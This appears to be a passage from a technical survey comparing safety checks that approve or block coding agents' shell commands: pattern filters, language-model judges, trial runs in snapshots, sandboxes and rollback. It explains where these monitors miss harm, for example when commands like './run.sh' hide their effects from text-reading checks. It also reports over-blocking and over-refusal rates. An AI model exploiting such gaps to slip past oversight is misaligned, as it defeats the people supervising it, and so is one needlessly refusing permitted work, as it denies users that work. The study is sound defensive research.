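| CAPER: the same model with the dialogue and observed effects | 1.0% | 7.8% |

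*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that is more careful than an ordinary blocklist. It parses each command and scores its structure, its program and flags, the paths it touches and any known risky patterns. It allows commands with a low total, blocks those with a high total and sends the rest to a language model. Reading the system file `/etc/os-release` scores low, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs when users log in, scores high. In their own test, Liu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.91% and an average delay of 2.32 milliseconds.

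CARE blocked only 2.0% of the twins, but it also blocked the harmful command in only 2.0% of the dangerous tasks. A command such as `./run.sh` contains almost nothing for its rules to match. The twins are the hardest possible case for a checker that reads text, so this result doesn't show how CARE handles commands whose text reveals the danger. On SABER, a separate set of 682 tasks with more varied harms, CARE reduced the share of harmed tasks from 19.7% to 15.0%, while CAPER reduced it to 6.7%.

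A language model that read only the text prevented more harm than CARE but blocked most of the twins. Given only the command, it blocked every twin that ran a bare script or a compiled program, but few or none of those that ran `make go`. It was apparently judging the kind of command, since it had no information about what the tool would do. Given the whole dialogue, it blocked both harmful and harmless tools more often.

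An alternative is to read the Makefile without running it. Wu and colleagues had a model predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every compiled one, because the predictions left the effects uncertain. Observing the effects removed that uncertainty in nearly every case.

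CAPER wrongly blocked one of the 102 twins (1.0%, with a 95% interval reaching 5.3%), and CARE wrongly blocked two (2.0%). This difference is too small to show that CAPER causes fewer wrong blocks. The test does show that CAPER can prevent far more of this kind of harm without blocking most of the twins, which the text-reading model did.

### What a trial run can miss

Wu and colleagues built both CAPER and the twins. The hidden harm always changes a local file, and comparing the files before and after the run is very good at finding such changes. The 102 twins also come from only 13 projects, so they provide less evidence than 102 unrelated tasks would.

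The 1.0% figure includes only blocks of the command that starts a twin's tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, and in about 20 of those it blocked only other commands. Some of those blocks may also have been wrong.

The SABER results also suggest a drawback that the twins don't measure. Agents completed 57.4% of SABER tasks safely without any approval system but only 48.6% with CAPER, while safe refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. SABER has no safe twins, so these figures don't show how many of the additional refusals were justified.

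CAPER switches the network off during the trial because a rollback can't undo anything outside the container. This makes ordinary downloads fail. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing access to approved package sites, since anything downloaded from them stays in the container and is removed by a rollback. For other traffic, they suggest a recording proxy, a program that intercepts requests and returns placeholder responses. Neither solution allows a realistic trial of a command meant to change a remote system, such as a deployment.

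One run may also be unrepresentative, because a program can behave differently depending on the date, random numbers or its environment. The model may misread even an accurate report. Neither test included an attacker who knew about CAPER and adapted to it, so the 7.8% shouldn't be taken as the rate for deliberate attacks.

### Slower checks that remove wrong blocks, and ones that add them

CAPER's approver worked well only when it could see the effects, but in other settings the text around a match may be enough. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files (instructions for agents) from public repositories and 150 malicious ones written by hand.

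| Scanner | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|
| ClawVet, 54 patterns | 50.4% | 89.3% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, fixed rules | 17.4% | 47.3% |
| SkillGate's 530 patterns alone | 27.1% | 90.0% |
| SkillGate with its language model | 1.13% | 76.9% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner with a language model | 0.73% | 18.0% |

When patterns flag a file, SkillGate sends excerpts from around the matches to a language model, which decides whether the file is malicious. The model cleared 389 of the 406 harmless files that the patterns had flagged, but it also cleared 20 malicious ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the relative costs in the expected-cost rule.

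Adding a model isn't enough by itself. With a model, Cisco's scanner had the lowest false positive rate, but mainly because it flagged so few files, and it missed more than four fifths of the malicious ones. A model's decisions can also change from one run to the next. In three runs on the same files, SkillGate wrongly flagged 7, 24 and 20 of them. Yang and colleagues say the provider may have updated the model between runs. Either way, a wrong block can appear or disappear without any change to the filter, so evaluators should run each test several times.

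*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports a result that seems to favor fixed rules over language models. The system it describes combines fixed rules with two kinds of language model, and Fokou tested it on 50 legitimate actions, including `npm install`, `make build` and sending email. The default configuration blocked none of them. The maximum-security configuration blocked 18 (36%), and all 18 blocks came from the models, not the rules.

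A small classifier caused 14 of these false positives. Fokou had trained it to find malicious instructions in text, but the maximum-security configuration also applied it to ordinary file contents, emails and web requests, and it flagged harmless ones with a confidence of 1.00. The default configuration skips the classifier for seven types of action it often misjudged.

The other 4 false positives came from a general-purpose model that receives the proposed action but not the conversation. Both configurations handle shell commands the same way, and Fokou attributes these blocks to random variation. The default configuration could therefore have blocked the same four actions on another run, raising its rate from zero to 8%. Even without this variation, zero false positives in 50 actions is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

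These studies don't show whether rules or models cause fewer wrong blocks in general. Skill files are long and full of sample commands and security terms, which give patterns many chances to match. Parallax's 50 actions are short and routine, and a set of close look-alikes might have triggered its rules more often. The results suggest that a second check helps when it suits the material and has the information needed to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. SkillGate's model could often tell from the surrounding text that a suspicious line was only an example. The safe twins have the same text as the dangerous versions, so a check had to look at their effects to tell them apart.

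### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, deny rules still apply first. According to Anthropic, the software then allows tools that only read, commands covered by the user's narrow allow rules, and file edits inside the project. A language model checks most other actions, including most shell commands, in up to two stages. In the first, it makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage examines the same action with step-by-step reasoning.

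| | Real actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Constructed data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks, but it lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may differ from other users'. They also include actions of every type, and many file operations never reach the model, so the rate of wrong blocks for shell commands alone may be higher than 0.4%.

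Auto mode has built-in exceptions for harmless actions that match its block rules, such as installing packages that the project already lists and pushing to the session's working branch. A text pattern could approximate both exceptions, but the model can also consider what the user asked for. According to Anthropic, most of the misses it examined were errors about permission rather than danger. For example, the model judged a forced push to be risky but took the request "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for it.

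The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the output of those actions. Anthropic removes the output so that malicious instructions in a file or web page can't influence the model's decision. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model can evaluate the script because writing it was one of the agent's actions. If the agent runs a Makefile that was already in the project, the model receives its contents only if the user or the agent repeats them.

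This difference helps explain why auto mode's results varied so much between two tests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its paid testers. In the test by Wu and colleagues, it blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, and 62.7% of those tasks ended in harm. It blocked the same share of the safe twins, 3.9%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so these figures may not match the product that users have. When they replaced auto mode's decisions with CAPER's inside Claude Code, using the same models, harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and CAPER blocked 2.0% of the safe twins.

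Anthropic has since given the model some facts about the project, such as git's list of uncommitted changes before a command like `git reset --hard`. If the list is empty, the reset can't destroy uncommitted edits to tracked files, so blocking it for that reason would be a mistake. Providing the list takes much less work than a trial run, and the same approach would suit any rule that needs only one missing fact.

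One company told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions include a refusal by auto mode, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how well the check works.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Runs started with `claude -p`, which can't ask the user anything, start in manual mode. Anyone who runs an overnight job this way therefore has to select auto mode or approve the necessary commands in advance.

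### Limiting what a command can do

An operating-system sandbox restricts which files a program can change and which network addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes this as setting boundaries in advance instead of asking about each command. The boundary applies to what the program does, so a commit isn't blocked because its message mentions `rm -rf`, and a script with a harmless name gets no extra access.

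A sandbox can still stop legitimate work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in protections of six coding agents on 23 programming tasks containing material planted to mislead the agent. The table shows the results for two kinds of restriction.

| Restriction | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Change in task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
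| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 percentage points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 percentage points |

The lost tasks have much the same effect as wrong blocks, although no pattern matched. A project can't download packages without a network, and an agent in read-only mode can't save its changes. Zhu and colleagues also found that command blocklists reduced successful attacks while task completion rose. The rise is surprising because blocklists restrict what agents can do. The blocklists may have stopped agents from being diverted from their tasks, or the rise may be due to chance.

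Allowing approved addresses and making only some folders writable should reduce these losses, but someone has to maintain the settings. Each new capability needs its own configuration, which Anthropic gives as a reason for also offering auto mode.

A sandbox doesn't solve the original problem with `make clean`. The agent needs write access to `src/` to do its job, so the sandbox also allows a command that deletes `src/`. Recovering from that mistake requires a copy of the files.

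#### Rollback without blocking

A system that saves the files before each command can let a local deletion run and restore the files afterwards. Nothing gets blocked, so there are no false positives, but somebody still has to notice the damage. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area, shows the agent a summary after each command and lets it undo them. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, 35.3% still ended in harm, including 3 of the 66 in which the agent undid changes and 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

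YoloFS also lets a person review the changes before they reach the real files, but the test stopped before that review, so a careful reviewer might have caught some of the remaining damage. On SABER, however, slightly more tasks ended in harm with YoloFS than when running without approval (21.2% against 19.7%), partly because a rollback cannot recover a password the agent has already sent.

Parallax copies files before an operation that would delete or overwrite them, and by default keeps up to 100 copies for 30 days. The user decides when to restore a copy, which is enough when a deleted build folder turns out to be needed.

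### Which check should decide

The right check depends on whether the text of a command or piece of code determines its effect, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The delays below come from different machines and test sets, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Situation | Example | What should decide | Measured delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text shows severe damage that nobody can undo | `rm -rf /` | A pattern on parsed tokens blocks alone | Under 1 ms for Fokou's fixed policy, 0.34 ms for the rules of Liu and colleagues |
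| A pattern matches, but the request or nearby text could make the command harmless | `git push --force` after the user asked to rewrite a branch | The pattern sends the command to a language model | About 2.1 s per check for Fokou, 2.2 s for Yang and colleagues |
| The effect depends on code in the project | `make clean`, `./run.sh` | A trial run in a snapshot, then a judgment of the effects | About 3.2 s to decide plus 0.5 s for the sandbox, and $0.0135 per task (Wu and colleagues) |
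| The damage stays in local files that someone can restore | `rm -rf build` | Let it run and keep a snapshot for rollback | About 0.35 s per snapshot and 1 s to restore one (Wu and colleagues) |
| The damage could leave the machine | A script that uploads files | A sandbox that admits only approved addresses | 24.5 points of task completion with network isolation (Zhu and colleagues), no figure for delay |

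The first row should contain only a few rules. A pattern belongs there if its matches are almost never legitimate, or if the possible damage outweighs the harm from wrong blocks under the expected-cost rule. If a task requires an irreversible change to a live system, a person should still review it.

In the second row, a false match causes a delay of about two seconds if the model clears it, so the pattern can be broader than one that blocks by itself. But the model receives only what the pattern flags. SkillGate's patterns missed 15 of the 150 malicious files, so those files never reached the model.

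For the third row, the filter should select commands that run project code, such as `make`, `npm run` and local scripts, because a list of dangerous words would miss `make clean`, which contains none. It should leave out simple commands such as `ls` and `git status`. Trial runs for all of the roughly 50 shell commands in an average session would add about three minutes. In the test by Wu and colleagues, approval also cost more than twice as much as the agent itself ($0.0135 against $0.0053 per task), although the agent used an inexpensive model.

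A filter's author also has to decide what happens when the slower check is unavailable. By default, Parallax allows its general-purpose model 100 checks a day, then relies on its rules and classifier. If a command is local and there is a recent snapshot, the filter can reasonably let it run and log it. If the command could send data out or change a remote system, the filter should block it and let the agent continue with the rest of the task.

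Snapshots and sandboxes also make some existing patterns unnecessary. Once a snapshot covers the project folder, a rule against `rm -rf node_modules` mostly produces false positives, and the blocklist's author can remove the rule. A rule against deleting a remote database has to stay because the snapshot doesn't include that database.
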